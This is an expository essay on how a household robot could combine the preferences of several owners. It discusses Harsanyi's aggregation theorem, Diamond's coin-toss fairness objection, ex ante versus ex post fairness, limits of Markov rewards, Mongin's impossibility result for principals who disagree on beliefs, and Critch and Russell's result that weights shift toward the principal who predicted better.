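Alice and Bob both want the last slice of cake. The robot can give it to Alice, give it to Bob or toss a fair coin. If neither has a better claim, many people would want it to toss the coin. Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the robot's own objective obeys the expected-utility axioms, and an objective that obeys them can't rank the coin toss above both other options.

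Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, used a case like this to argue against Harsanyi. Suppose whoever eats the slice gets a utility of 1 and the other person gets 0. With equal weights, flipping a coin scores the same as giving Alice the slice, as in the earlier choice between two one-sided evenings. Diamond preferred the coin flip because it gives Bob a "fair shake". He concluded that expected-utility theory should not govern social choices, even if it governs individual ones.

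The tie follows from the independence axiom, whatever the formula. Suppose the robot ranks "Alice gets it" and "Bob gets it" equally. By independence, swapping one for the other on one side of a coin toss leaves the toss as good as before. So "heads Alice, tails Bob" is as good as "heads Bob, tails Bob", which means giving Bob the slice. If the claims differ slightly, the toss is worse than giving the slice to the person with the stronger claim. With scores of 1 for Alice and 0.99 for Bob, the toss scores 0.995, so the robot gives Alice the slice, though someone who cares about fair chances would hardly let a 1% difference decide it.

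Some reasons for tossing a coin are compatible with the axioms. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, recall the trial of a seaman who had helped throw passengers out of an overloaded longboat in 1841. The judge thought the crew should have drawn lots, partly because a lottery guards against partiality. Preventing partiality improves the outcome, so an expected-utility objective can count it. Diamond, however, claims that the coin is better even when nobody is corrupt.

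### Replies to Diamond

Harsanyi answered in 1975 that a social planner must meet the ordinary standards of rationality. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, side with Sen's response that this begs the question, since Diamond's example tests what those standards should be.

Harsanyi also argued that chance has already decided who is Alice and who is Bob. The impartial observer of his second theorem is equally likely to be either, so giving Alice the slice already offers the observer a half chance of cake, and the coin adds nothing. He called this earlier draw the "great lottery of life". The economist Simon Grant and three colleagues replied in 2010 that a lottery over who you are differs from a lottery over what you get, and that the same axioms need not apply to both.

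To support his point, Harsanyi imagined genetic engineers reallocating genes at random, which hardly anyone would think fairer than accepting nature's allocation. Epstein and Segal agree with him about the genes, because in their theory a natural lottery is as good as an artificial one, and a new toss has value only if earlier ones have not already evened out the chances. But the theory does not specify how far back to count earlier lotteries. The robot owes Bob a toss if the count starts tonight, but may owe him nothing if it starts at birth.

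Others have tried to keep the axioms by describing the outcomes more fully. If "Bob loses a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Bob goes without because the robot picked Alice", the robot can score the fair loss higher, and preferring the coin then violates no axiom. In *Fairness and risk attitudes*, Bradley and Stefánsson (2023) credit this reply to the philosopher John Broome. They see some truth in it but say that someone still has to show how to redescribe the outcomes without contradiction. One difficulty is that the axioms apply to every lottery, including one that yields "Alice wins a fair toss" with certainty, which cannot exist.

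Bradley and Stefánsson explore a different answer, in which chances themselves are good for people. In their example, two patients have equal claims to one donated kidney. If the kidney is worth 1 to each patient and a half chance of it is worth 0.6, a planner who adds up these values gets 1.2 for the lottery and 1 for choosing a patient directly. The planner can keep adding, but the patients no longer have expected-utility preferences, so this answer gives up a different premise of the theorem.

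### An objective that prefers the coin

Epstein and Segal keep independence for the principals but drop it for the aggregate, replacing it with two conditions that apply when the aggregate ranks two options equally. The first, which is weaker than independence, requires a 30–70 lottery between the options to be as good as a 70–30 lottery. The second, which is incompatible with independence, requires a fair coin toss between the options to be strictly better than either one if some principals disagree about which is better. Together with strong Pareto and continuity, these conditions imply that the objective is a quadratic function of the principals' expected utilities.

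One member of this family for two people is

W = a(u₁² + u₂²) + 2u₁u₂

where a is at least 0 and less than 1. With a = ½, giving Alice the slice scores ½ and the coin scores ¾. As a approaches 1, W approaches (u₁ + u₂)², which ranks options as the plain sum does, and the advantage of the coin disappears. The formula assumes that the designer can compare Alice's utility levels with Bob's, which their preferences alone do not allow.

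Any objective that prefers the coin seems to make the robot keep tossing and never serve the cake. Suppose the coin lands on Alice. The robot still has one slice and two people who want it, so if tossing was better before, it should be better now.

Epstein and Segal answer that the toss has changed the situation, because Bob has now had his chance. One of their examples shows how an objective can take account of this. Alice and Bob compete for one unit of health, worth 10 to whoever gets it. They also share two units of money, and one unit is worth 2 to a person while both are worth 3. The objective is the product of their expected utilities. The best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money. Each then expects 5 + 2 = 7, and the product is 49.

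If Alice wins the toss, carrying out the plan leaves her with 12 and Bob with 2, a product of 24. Giving both units of money to Bob instead would leave Alice with 10 and Bob with 3, a product of 30, so a robot that considered only this outcome would abandon the plan. The robot can avoid this by also counting the outcome in which Alice loses, which would have left her with 2 and Bob with 12. Averaged over both outcomes, the plan gives each of them 7, a product of 49, while the change gives Alice 6 and Bob 7.5, a product of 45. The robot therefore keeps to the plan, but to do so it has to remember the outcome that didn't happen.

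### Equal chances or equal results

Diamond's coin toss gives the principals equal prospects, but one still gets cake and the other gets none. The toss is therefore fair ex ante, judged by expected utilities before the toss, but not ex post, judged by what people end up with.

Ex ante and ex post fairness can rank the same options in opposite orders. Mongin and Pivato give an example from Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico. One option gives Alice 3 and Bob 1 for certain. The other gives 4 to the winner of a coin toss and 0 to the loser. The coin toss is fairer ex ante, since each person expects 2. The certain option is fairer ex post, since the gap is always 2 instead of 4.

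Ex post fairness can also override everyone's preferences. Suppose a coin flip gives either Alice or Bob 81 and the other 9, so each expects 45. In an alternative gamble, the amounts are 64 and 25, so each expects 44.5. Both prefer the first gamble. An aggregate that favours equality by adding the square roots of the final amounts scores the first gamble at 9 + 3 = 12 and the second at 8 + 5 = 13, so it selects the second.

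Fleurbaey (2006), in *Assessing risky social decisions*, defends the ex post approach against Diamond. His method replaces each unequal result with the equal level that would be just as good, then averages those levels over the outcomes. If we judge results by the sum of their square roots, 81 and 9 are as good as 36 each, and 64 and 25 are as good as 42.25 each. Mongin and Pivato note that a rule of this kind respects unanimous preferences when nobody faces risk or everyone faces the same risk, but not always. It also ranks Diamond's coin no higher than choosing Alice, so it does not satisfy anyone who shares Diamond's intuition.

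The economists Elchanan Ben-Porath, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed one compromise, which is to score an option by several weighted averages over people and outcomes and keep the lowest. With one set of weights that Mongin and Pivato work through, giving each person half the good scores 0.5, tossing a coin for it scores 0.4, and giving it all to Alice scores 0.3. This ranking respects both kinds of fairness, but the designer has to justify a whole set of weights.

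### Two evenings, two slices

When the robot makes the same choice repeatedly, ex post fairness requires it to remember what it did. Suppose there is one slice tonight and one tomorrow, and write AB for giving tonight's slice to Alice and tomorrow's to Bob. A robot that tosses a fresh coin each evening produces AA, AB, BA and BB with probability ¼ each. Alice and Bob each expect one slice, as they would if they took turns, but half the time one of them gets both.

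| Policy | Expected slices (Alice, Bob) | Smaller expected share | Average of the smaller actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take turns | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a coin each evening | 1, 1 | 1 | ½ |
| Toss once, winner gets both | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always give Alice the slice | 2, 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ex ante, the top three policies tie. Ex post, taking turns is best.

Suppose the designer wants AB and BA to be optimal and AA and BB not to be. Let r₁(A) be the reward for giving Alice tonight's slice and r₂(A) the reward for giving her tomorrow's, and define r₁(B) and r₂(B) in the same way for Bob. These four numbers can be anything, and any discounting is already inside them. Then

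AA + BB = r₁(A) + r₂(A) + r₁(B) + r₂(B) = AB + BA

If AB and BA are both optimal, they earn the same total, M, and no other sequence earns more. The totals for AA and BB must then add up to 2M. Since neither can exceed M, each is exactly M, so AA and BB are optimal too. This is the same argument as for the window blinds earlier, and it still holds if the reward changes from one evening to the next.

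An additive reward can make one fair sequence uniquely optimal. A reward of 1 for serving Alice tonight and 1 for serving Bob tomorrow gives AB 2, AA and BB 1 each, and BA 0. But BA, which is just as fair, comes last. The schedule can also become unfair when something unexpected happens. If Alice is out tonight and Bob eats the slice, the robot still earns its reward tomorrow by serving Bob again.

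If the state records who ate on the first night (a case of state augmentation), a reward of 1 for serving the other person on the second night is enough. AB and BA then earn 1, and AA and BB earn 0.

The two kinds of fairness violate different premises of Harsanyi's theorem. An ex ante rule that prefers the coin violates independence. The ex post rule in the table's last column averages a score for each history, so it obeys the expected-utility axioms. It violates Pareto indifference instead, because it prefers taking turns to the nightly coin even though Alice and Bob each expect one slice either way. If Alice and Bob themselves dislike lopsided results, their own utilities depend on the history, and a weighted sum of those utilities can favour taking turns without violating either premise.

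### Maximin and Nash welfare

Two common measures of fairness between principals use their returns, the discounted sums of their rewards. Maximin ranks policies by the return of the principal who does worst. Nash welfare multiplies the returns together, assuming they are positive.

Suppose one policy gives Alice 2 and Bob 8, and another gives each of them 3. Maximin chooses the equal policy, since its lowest return is 3 rather than 2. Nash welfare chooses the unequal one, since the product of its returns is 16 rather than 9. If we double Alice's numbers, the returns become (4, 8) and (6, 3). The Nash ranking stays the same, as it does in bargaining, but maximin switches to the unequal policy. So a designer who uses maximin has to decide how Alice's units compare with Bob's.

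Both measures can be ex ante, applied to expected returns, or ex post, applied to the returns in each history and then averaged. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study when a single Markov reward, in the same environment and with the same discount factor, can rank all policies as a given ex ante criterion does. They prove that if any such reward exists, a fixed weighted sum of the principals' rewards also works. They describe this as a version of Harsanyi's theorem for reinforcement learning. It does not follow directly from the original theorem, because Harsanyi's proof uses every possible lottery over outcomes, and an agent's policies can produce only some of them.

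The table gives their results for three criteria.

| Criterion | How it ranks policies | When a Markov reward can match it |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | By the lowest expected return | The same principal's return is lowest, or tied for lowest, under every policy |
| Lexicographic | By Alice's expected return, using Bob's only to break ties | One of them is indifferent among all policies, or their rankings are identical or exactly reversed |
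| Threshold count | By how many principals reach a set return | No principal has a threshold that some policies reach and others miss |

The exceptions are cases in which the criterion involves no trade-off. If Bob is always worse off than Alice, for example, maximin just means maximizing Bob's return.

We can check the maximin result with one slice of cake. If the robot gives it to Alice with probability p and otherwise to Bob, their expected returns are p and 1 − p. Maximin and Nash welfare are both highest at p = ½. A reward gives the policy a value of p × r(A) + (1 − p) × r(B). This is linear in p, so it is highest at p = 0 or p = 1, unless r(A) = r(B), in which case every p is optimal. Adding memory to the state can't help, because the robot makes only one decision and has nothing to remember. A reward that depends on history can therefore express ex post maximin but not, in general,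 the ex ante version.

Skalse and Abate suggest that the best policy for maximin may depend on how much each principal has already received. This is right for an agent that can't randomize, but by a standard result on discounted MDPs, a memoryless randomized policy can match the expected returns of any policy with memory. Fairness in expected returns (ex ante) therefore needs randomization rather than memory, while fairness in the returns principals actually receive (ex post) needs a record of what each has received.

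Their results also depend on a strict meaning of "express", in which the reward has to rank every pair of policies correctly, including bad ones. If the reward only has to make one chosen policy optimal, a Markov reward exists for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. Skalse and Abate defend the strict meaning by arguing that learning algorithms in complex environments rarely find the best policy, so the reward has to rank the imperfect ones correctly too. This is a good argument for a robot that learns by trial and error, but a weaker one for a small problem that the designer can solve exactly.

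### Keeping a record

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023), in *Remembering to Be Fair*, make the record of who got what part of the problem. They score each history by how well every principal has done so far, and each policy by the average score of the histories it produces, so their measure is ex post.

Alamdari and colleagues also ask when to check for fairness. They call fairness at the end long-term, fairness at regular intervals periodic, and fairness at every step anytime. Suppose two countries are each due 40,000 vaccine doses over four months. If one receives 20,000 in each of the first two months and the other receives 20,000 in each of the last two, their totals are equal at the end, but after two months one has 40,000 doses and the other has none. Monthly shipments of 10,000 to each country are fair at every check, but a designer who checks only at the end would accept any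 order of delivery that gives equal totals.

How much memory a fair reward needs depends on how each principal's score is defined. A finite memory is provably enough exactly when each score can take only finitely many values and a machine with a fixed number of internal states can work out the current values from the history. A running total doesn't meet this condition because it can grow without limit. In practice, the robot may not run long enough for the totals to grow too large, so it may be able to store them.

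Storing totals multiplies the number of situations the agent has to learn about. To speed up learning, Alamdari and colleagues use the fact that the designer knows how the record changes. If a robot serves Alice when the count is 3 to 2, it can also work out what would have followed had the count been 5 to 0, and learn from both. They tested the method in a simulated shop that bakes one doughnut per step for five customers, who are not always at the counter. Each run lasted 100 steps, and the reward after each step was a version of Nash welfare (the sum of the logarithms of one plus each customer's doughnuts). The method reached higher Nash welfare than the learning agents they compared it with. One of those agents had no explicit record and learned what to remember, and it beat some of the agents that kept one.

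*Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes giving older allocations less weight, so that the record stays bounded however long the agent runs. With a factor of 0.9, for example, the robot multiplies each person's score by 0.9 every evening and adds 1 for whoever gets the slice, so no score ever exceeds 10. The drawback is that old unfairness also counts for less. If the robot gives Alice every slice for two months, her score is 9.98 ahead of Bob's. After a year it is 10 ahead, so the robot treats Bob's year without cake almost exactly like two months without it.

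## Principals who disagree about the facts: the one-shot impossibility

In the cake and dinner problems, Alice and Bob competed for the same things but agreed on the odds of every coin toss. Harsanyi's theorem depends on that agreement. Its lotteries are like bets at a roulette table, where anyone can work out the odds. Many decisions are more like bets on a horse race, where people can disagree about the odds. In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) point out that much social disagreement is about which policies will bring peace and prosperity, which almost everybody wants.

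According to Metschl's *Agents in Discord*, Harsanyi replied that rational people with the same information have the same beliefs, so any disagreement must come from a difference in information. The economist Robert Aumann later supported this with a theorem. If two people start from the same prior, update it by Bayes' rule and have common knowledge of their current probabilities (each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on), those probabilities must be equal. By this standard, the principals in Critch and Russell's model, who know each other's beliefs and still disagree, must have started from different priors.

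Metschl's objection to Harsanyi is practical. Sharing information may eventually lead Alice and Bob to agree on the facts, but the robot has to decide about the dog this evening.

### When the average overrules everyone

Metschl adapts an example that the decision theorist Howard Raiffa published in 1968. Alice and Bob must choose between two options, x and y, whose value depends on which of two states occurs. Here the states are a dry evening and a wet one. As before, Alice puts the chance of rain at 80% and Bob puts it at 30%.

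| | If dry | If it rains | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, x | 10 | 3 | 4.4 |
| Alice, y | 1 | 6 | 5.0 |
| Bob, x | 2 | 9 | 4.1 |
| Bob, y | 9 | 2 | 6.9 |
| Average, x | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Average, y | 5 | 4 | 4.45 |

Alice and Bob both prefer y, Alice because she expects rain and Bob because he doesn't. A robot that averages their utilities and their beliefs (giving a 55% chance of rain) chooses x instead.

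In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) proved that other ways of combining beliefs and utilities separately do no better than averaging. They required the group's beliefs to depend only on the members' beliefs, and its values only on the members' values. The group must also hold any belief that all its members share, and its decisions must always be Pareto-optimal. The only way to meet all these requirements is to always adopt one particular member's beliefs, whatever the others believe.

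The separation requirement is the easiest to question. It is reasonable if the robot's belief is meant to be a good forecast, because Alice's taste in food is no evidence about the weather. But if the robot only has to satisfy both owners, perhaps its belief could also depend on what they want.

### Mongin's theorem and its proof

That would not help, because Mongin proved a similar result without the separation requirement. In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1995), he took a single group with given beliefs and utilities and asked what an aggregate with one belief and one utility function must look like if it respects the group's unanimous preferences. He did not restrict where the aggregate's belief and utility function come from.

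That paper uses Leonard Savage's theory of choice, which requires events that one can divide ever more finely. Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* gives a simpler proof that needs only a finite number of states. A plan specifies an outcome, or a lottery over outcomes, for each state. Everyone agrees on the odds within lotteries but may disagree about how likely the states are.

Let P₁(s), P₂(s) and P₀(s) be the probabilities that Alice, Bob and the robot assign to state s, and let u₁, u₂ and u₀ be their utilities. We normalize the utilities so that leaving the house as it is has utility 0 for all three. The proof has five steps.

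1. Alice, Bob and the robot agree on the odds of a coin toss between two plans, so the proof of Harsanyi's theorem still works. Under Pareto indifference, the robot's expected utility for any plan is w₁ times Alice's expected utility plus w₂ times Bob's, where each uses their own beliefs.

2. Consider the plan "do x if state s occurs, and otherwise leave the house as it is". Step 1 gives

   P₀(s)u₀(x) = w₁P₁(s)u₁(x) + w₂P₂(s)u₂(x)

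3. Now consider the plan "do x in every state". Each person's probabilities add up to 1, so

   u₀(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x)

4. Multiply the equation in step 3 by P₀(s) and subtract the one in step 2:

   w₁[P₀(s) − P₁(s)]u₁(x) + w₂[P₀(s) − P₂(s)]u₂(x) = 0

5. Choose an x that matters to Alice but not to Bob, so that u₂(x) = 0. Then w₁[P₀(s) − P₁(s)] must be 0 in every state. Either Alice's weight is 0 or the robot's belief is the same as hers. An x that matters only to Bob gives the same result for him.

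If Alice and Bob hold different beliefs, the robot can't share both, so at least one of them has a weight of 0.

A small example shows how the equations conflict. Suppose that cleaning the study is worth 1 to Alice and 0 to Bob, cleaning the workshop is worth 0 to Alice and 1 to Bob, and the two have equal weights of 1. The robot's objective must then assign these values:

| Plan (otherwise do nothing) | Alice expects | Bob expects | Required value |
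|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the study if it rains | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Clean the study if it is dry | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Clean the workshop if it rains | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Clean the workshop if it is dry | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Let p be the robot's probability of rain and a the utility it gives to a clean study. The first two rows require pa = 0.8 and (1 − p)a = 0.2, so a = 1 and p = 0.8. By the same calculation, the last two rows require p = 0.3. Changing the weights changes the utilities of the two rooms, but the study rows still require p = 0.8 and the workshop rows p = 0.3, unless one of the weights is 0.

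### What counts as a dictator

An overall dictator, in Mongin's terminology, is a principal whose belief and utility are both the same as the aggregate's. Nobody has to have seized control. With two principals whose beliefs differ and whose utilities are neither equivalent nor exactly opposed, the outcome depends on the Pareto condition:

- Under Pareto indifference, the robot either copies one principal completely or keeps that principal's beliefs and reverses all their preferences.
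- Under weak or semistrong Pareto, it must copy one principal.
- Under strong Pareto, no objective works. If the robot copies Alice, it is indifferent between doing nothing and cleaning the workshop, although Bob prefers a clean workshop and Alice doesn't mind.

With three or more principals, the proof requires each principal to prefer one outcome (or lottery) to another when everyone else is indifferent between the two. Harsanyi's theorem holds without this condition, but Mongin's doesn't.

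For example, suppose Alice and Bob have the same tastes, and their forecasts of an 80% and a 30% chance of rain average 55%. Carol and Dan share a different set of tastes, and their forecasts of 60% and 50% also average 55%. With equal weights, the robot can use a 55% chance of rain and add up all four utilities, because the differences within each pair cancel out. No one is a dictator, and the robot respects every unanimous preference. But if Dan changes his forecast to 40%, the pairs' averages differ and equal weights no longer work.

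Mongin also proved a mirror-image result for principals whose beliefs are independent, meaning that nobody's probabilities are a weighted combination of the others'. (This requires at least as many states as principals.) The aggregate's belief must then be a weighted combination of theirs, P₀ = c₁P₁ + … + cₙPₙ. Substituting this into the equation in step 2 gives cᵢu₀ = wᵢuᵢ for every principal i. So every principal with a non-zero weight must have the aggregate's utility function, up to a change of scale or sign.

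The robot can therefore combine the objectives of a group that disagrees about facts or about values, but not about both. If Alice and Bob share beliefs, it can add their utilities, and if they share utilities, it can average their beliefs.

### Do the premises hold?

**The aggregate has a single belief.** In Mongin's example, an insurer asks a panel of experts to rank possible policies and then has to rank the policies too. Mongin thinks it natural to hold the insurer to the same standard of rationality as the experts, since the insurer is a person making decisions. The same standard seems reasonable for a robot, though Diamond would object when fairness is at stake.

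The principals may not have precise beliefs. Perhaps Alice thinks the chance of rain is between 50% and 80%, Bob thinks it is between 30% and 60%, and each prefers one plan to another only if it is better at every probability in their range. The robot can then rank plans by a weighted sum of their expected utilities at 55%, which is in both ranges. If Alice and Bob both prefer a plan, it is better for each of them at 55%, so the robot prefers it too. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) cites a 2016 result by Danan and colleagues that some overlap is necessary for the aggregate to take everyone's tastes into account. Vaguer beliefs make overlap more likely, but if Bob's range stops at 40%, the impossibility returns.

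Mongin thinks the Pareto principle is the premise to give up. We usually defend it by arguing that people are sovereign over their own values. But a preference between uncertain plans depends on both values and forecasts, so the principle protects both. People are not sovereign over facts such as the weather, and others may criticise Alice's forecast if the evidence is against it.

Pareto indifference can make the robot ignore evidence. Suppose Alice and Bob both start at a 50% chance of rain, then each reads a different weather report that raises their estimate to 80%. If the reports are independent, a robot that knows about both should multiply the odds of 4 to 1 from each, which gives 16 to 1, or about 94%. But Alice and Bob are both indifferent between a prize if it rains and a lottery with an 80% chance of the same prize. Pareto indifference therefore requires the robot to be indifferent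 too, so it must put the chance of rain at 80%.

Aggregation becomes possible under weaker conditions. Gilboa and colleagues apply Pareto indifference only to options whose odds everyone agrees on, which allows the aggregate's belief and utility to both be weighted sums of the principals' own. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, keeps only a minimal Pareto condition and requires the group to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. The only continuous rules that meet both requirements add up utilities but combine beliefs by a weighted geometric average.

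When a robot takes the ordinary average of two forecasts, the result can depend on whether it averages before or after new evidence arrives. Suppose dark clouds are four times as likely on a wet evening as on a dry one. If the robot averages Alice's and Bob's forecasts to 55% and then sees the clouds, its forecast rises to 83%. If Alice and Bob see the clouds first and the robot then averages their revised forecasts, the result is 79%. Taking the geometric average of the odds gives 84% in either order. However, a robot that uses geometric averaging can still choose x over y in Raiffa's case.

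Step 3 of the proof assumes that the value of an outcome doesn't depend on the state, because it assigns x the same utility whether it rains or not. This premise is often false for a single person. An umbrella is worth more in the rain, and Mongin mentions the standard example of a fortune, which may matter less to someone in a state where they die. One could redefine the outcome as "having an umbrella in the rain", but then the plan in step 3 would have to provide that outcome on a dry evening, which is impossible.

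### Letting the weights depend on the state

If the robot's utilities can depend on the state, the equation in step 2 no longer leads to a contradiction. We can divide it by the robot's probability to get the utility that the robot must use in state s:

u₀(x, s) = [w₁P₁(s)/P₀(s)]u₁(x) + [w₂P₂(s)/P₀(s)]u₂(x)

This is a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities in each state, with each principal's weight higher in the states they thought more likely. The robot's expected utility for a plan is then w₁ times Alice's expected utility plus w₂ times Bob's, so it satisfies even strong Pareto when w₁ and w₂ are positive.

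In the cleaning example, with w₁ = w₂ = 1, the weights are as follows for two possible choices of the robot's belief.

| Robot's probability of rain | Alice's and Bob's weights if it rains | Alice's and Bob's weights if it is dry |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 and 0.6 | 0.4 and 1.4 |
| 80% | 1 and 0.375 | 1 and 3.5 |

Suppose the robot can either clean the study if it rains and the workshop if it doesn't, or spend half its time on each room whatever the weather. The half-and-half plan is worth 0.6 to each owner. By their own forecasts, Alice expects 0.8 from the weather-dependent plan and Bob expects 0.7, so both prefer it. A robot that gives each clean room a fixed utility of 1 scores the weather-dependent plan at 1 and the half-and-half plan at 1.2, whatever its belief about rain, so it chooses the half-and-half plan. With the weights in either row of the table, the scores are 1.5 and 1.2,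 and the robot chooses the weather-dependent plan.

The drawback is that the robot acts as if it cared more about the study on wet evenings, though neither Alice nor Bob does. Its belief also becomes arbitrary, since both rows of the table produce the same choices. Mongin considers this unacceptable. He argues that if we can't tell what probabilities the aggregate holds, little is left of the requirement that it be Bayesian.

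Mongin therefore tries a theory by Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind that recovers people's beliefs even when their utilities depend on the state. It adds hypothetical questions, such as which plan Alice would prefer if she thought rain and dry weather equally likely. Comparing her answers with her actual preferences separates her beliefs from her utilities. He doubts that everyone could make sense of questions about beliefs they don't hold.

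If the robot must respect unanimous answers to these questions too, the impossibility partly returns. Unanimity requires fixed weights when everyone assumes the same probabilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, but weights proportional to wᵢPᵢ(s)/P₀(s) for the principals' actual preferences. Both can hold only if this ratio is the same in every state, so the robot must again share the beliefs of any principal it gives weight to.

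However, this argument applies only to states where the principals' utilities are independent. In one of Mongin's examples, a climber and a quiet holidaymaker want different things in good weather but don't care what they do in bad weather, so only their good-weather preferences can restrict the aggregate's beliefs. He also gives an example without a dictator, with three people and three states. Each person rules out a different state and gives the other two equal probability, while the aggregate gives each state a probability of ⅓.

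A designer who only needs the robot to choose well can ignore the hypothetical questions and let the weights vary. The robot's belief doesn't affect the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's, because P₀(s) cancels and leaves w₁P₁(s)/(w₂P₂(s)). With equal initial weights, the ratio is 8 to 3 if it rains and 2 to 7 if it doesn't. Critch and Russell show that the ratio changes in the same way with each new observation when an agent keeps observing and acting.

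## Why priority shifts to the principal who predicted better

When Alice and Bob disagreed about the rain, the robot could respect both their preferences only by giving each person more weight in the weather they had thought more likely. That example involved a single decision, but a household robot makes thousands, and between decisions it keeps observing things that its owners may have predicted differently.

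Three papers work out what must happen to the weights in that case. Critch (2017) proved the main theorem in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, and Critch and Russell restated it with a stricter definition of Pareto optimality. In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) also built a small agent that follows the theorem.

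### A bet on the colour of a cake

All three papers use the same example. A robot is about to find a cake, which it can give to Alice, split in half or give to Bob. Each values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that the cake will look red to the robot and a 10% chance that it will look green. Bob's probabilities are the reverse. Neither cares about the colour, and each knows what the other believes.

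If the robot always splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when the cake is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this plan.

The plan is a bet on the cake's colour, and the winner gets the cake. Critch and Russell compare it to a $100 bet on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. His birth year may not otherwise affect anyone's decisions, but whoever holds the money now has to find it out. Likewise, the robot has a reason to look at the cake's colour. A robot that couldn't see colours could do no better for both than 20 each, so Alice and Bob would each give up as much as 7 to let it look.

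The robot has three options for each colour, which makes nine plans that don't involve chance. Five of them are Pareto-optimal.

| If the cake is red | If it is green | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Alice | All to Alice | 30 | 0 |
| All to Alice | Split | 29 | 18 |
| All to Alice | All to Bob | 27 | 27 |
| Split | All to Bob | 18 | 29 |
| All to Bob | All to Bob | 0 | 30 |

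Always splitting the cake is not on the list because the plan in the middle row is better for both Alice and Bob. The list also leaves out three plans that favour Alice when the cake is green or Bob when it is red, because each person thinks that colour is the less likely one.

Suppose the robot looks at the cake and then maximizes r times Alice's utility plus (1 − r) times Bob's, with the same r for both colours. Giving Alice the cake scores 30r, splitting it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r). None of these scores depends on the colour.

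| Alice's weight r | What the robot does | Who loses compared with the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Below ⅓ | Gives Bob the cake | Alice expects 0 |
| Exactly ⅓ | Splits it or gives it to Bob (a tie) | Alice expects at most 20 |
| Between ⅓ and ⅔ | Splits it | Both expect 20 |
| Exactly ⅔ | Splits it or gives it to Alice (a tie) | Bob expects at most 20 |
| Above ⅔ | Gives Alice the cake | Bob expects 0 |

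The ties need a separate check, because the robot could use the colour to break them. At r = ⅓, for example, it could split a red cake and give Bob a green one, so that Alice expects 18 and Bob expects 29. Alice never gets more than half a cake at this weight, so she can't expect more than 20. Whatever r is, at least one of them expects less than the 27 they would each expect from the bet.

### From Pareto optimality to weights

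The proof of the general theorem starts by plotting each policy as a point, with Alice's expected utility on the horizontal axis and Bob's on the vertical axis, each calculated from that person's own beliefs. The robot may toss a coin at the outset to choose which of two policies to follow throughout. Varying the coin's bias gives every point on the straight line between the two, so the points fill a convex shape, one with no dents. In the cake example, the upper right edge of the shape joins the five plans in the first table.

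A Pareto-optimal policy lies on this edge. Because the shape has no dents, we can lay a straight line against it at that point so that the whole shape is on one side. The slope of the line gives the weights. So for any Pareto-optimal policy there are weights w₁ and w₂, adding up to 1, for which the policy maximizes

w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂]

E₁ is the average under Alice's probabilities, and E₂ is the average under Bob's. With equal weights, the cake bet scores 27, the plans just above and below it in the table each score 23.5, and always splitting the cake scores 20. The bet is the best plan for any weight on Alice between 2/11 and 9/11, or about 0.18 to 0.82.

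Whether a weight can be zero depends on the definition of Pareto optimality. Critch and Russell use the strict definition, under which no change can benefit one principal without harming another. This definition requires both weights to be positive, as strong Pareto does in Harsanyi's theorem. But Critch and Russell's theorem allows zero weights, so it doesn't quite match their definition. Critch's first paper and the one by Desai and colleagues count a policy as Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for both principals, and nonnegative weights fit that definition exactly.

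### A coin that nobody tosses

The weighted sum above uses two sets of probabilities, which makes it awkward to maximize step by step, so the next part of the proof turns it into an ordinary problem with one set.

The weighted sum w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂] is also the robot's expected payoff in a single POMDP that starts with one coin flip, whose result the robot cannot see. With probability w₁ the coin lands on Alice's side, the world works as Alice believes it does, and the payoff is Alice's utility. With probability w₂ it lands on Bob's side, the world works as Bob believes, and the payoff is Bob's utility. A policy is therefore Pareto-optimal exactly when it is optimal for a POMDP of this kind.

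By Richard Bellman's principle of optimality, an optimal policy for such a problem must choose the best action after every history it can reach, given what the agent has learned by then, and it can ignore histories that didn't happen. By Bayes' rule, the robot's probability that the coin landed on Alice's side is proportional to w₁ × P₁(o | a), where P₁(o | a) is the probability, under Alice's beliefs, of everything the robot has observed, given the actions it took. The same holds for Bob, with w₂ and P₂.

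Putting these together, a policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if, for some pair of starting weights, its choice after every history maximizes

w₁P₁(o | a) × E₁[U₁ | history, choice] + w₂P₂(o | a) × E₂[U₂ | history, choice]

Under the theorem, after each new observation, the robot multiplies each principal's weight by the probability that principal had given to that observation. The robot's own actions don't change the relative weights, because Alice and Bob both know its policy and agree on how likely each action was.

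If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, P₁ and P₂ are always equal, so they cancel as a common factor and leave the fixed weights of Harsanyi's theorem. With equal starting weights, the ratio is 8 to 3 in Alice's favour once the robot knows that it is raining, which matches the one-shot result.

The theorem also extends to any number of principals. The utilities can depend on the whole sequence of states, so they don't have to be sums of step-by-step rewards. With two principals, if a history has zero probability under both of their beliefs, both terms are zero and the theorem doesn't restrict what the robot does.

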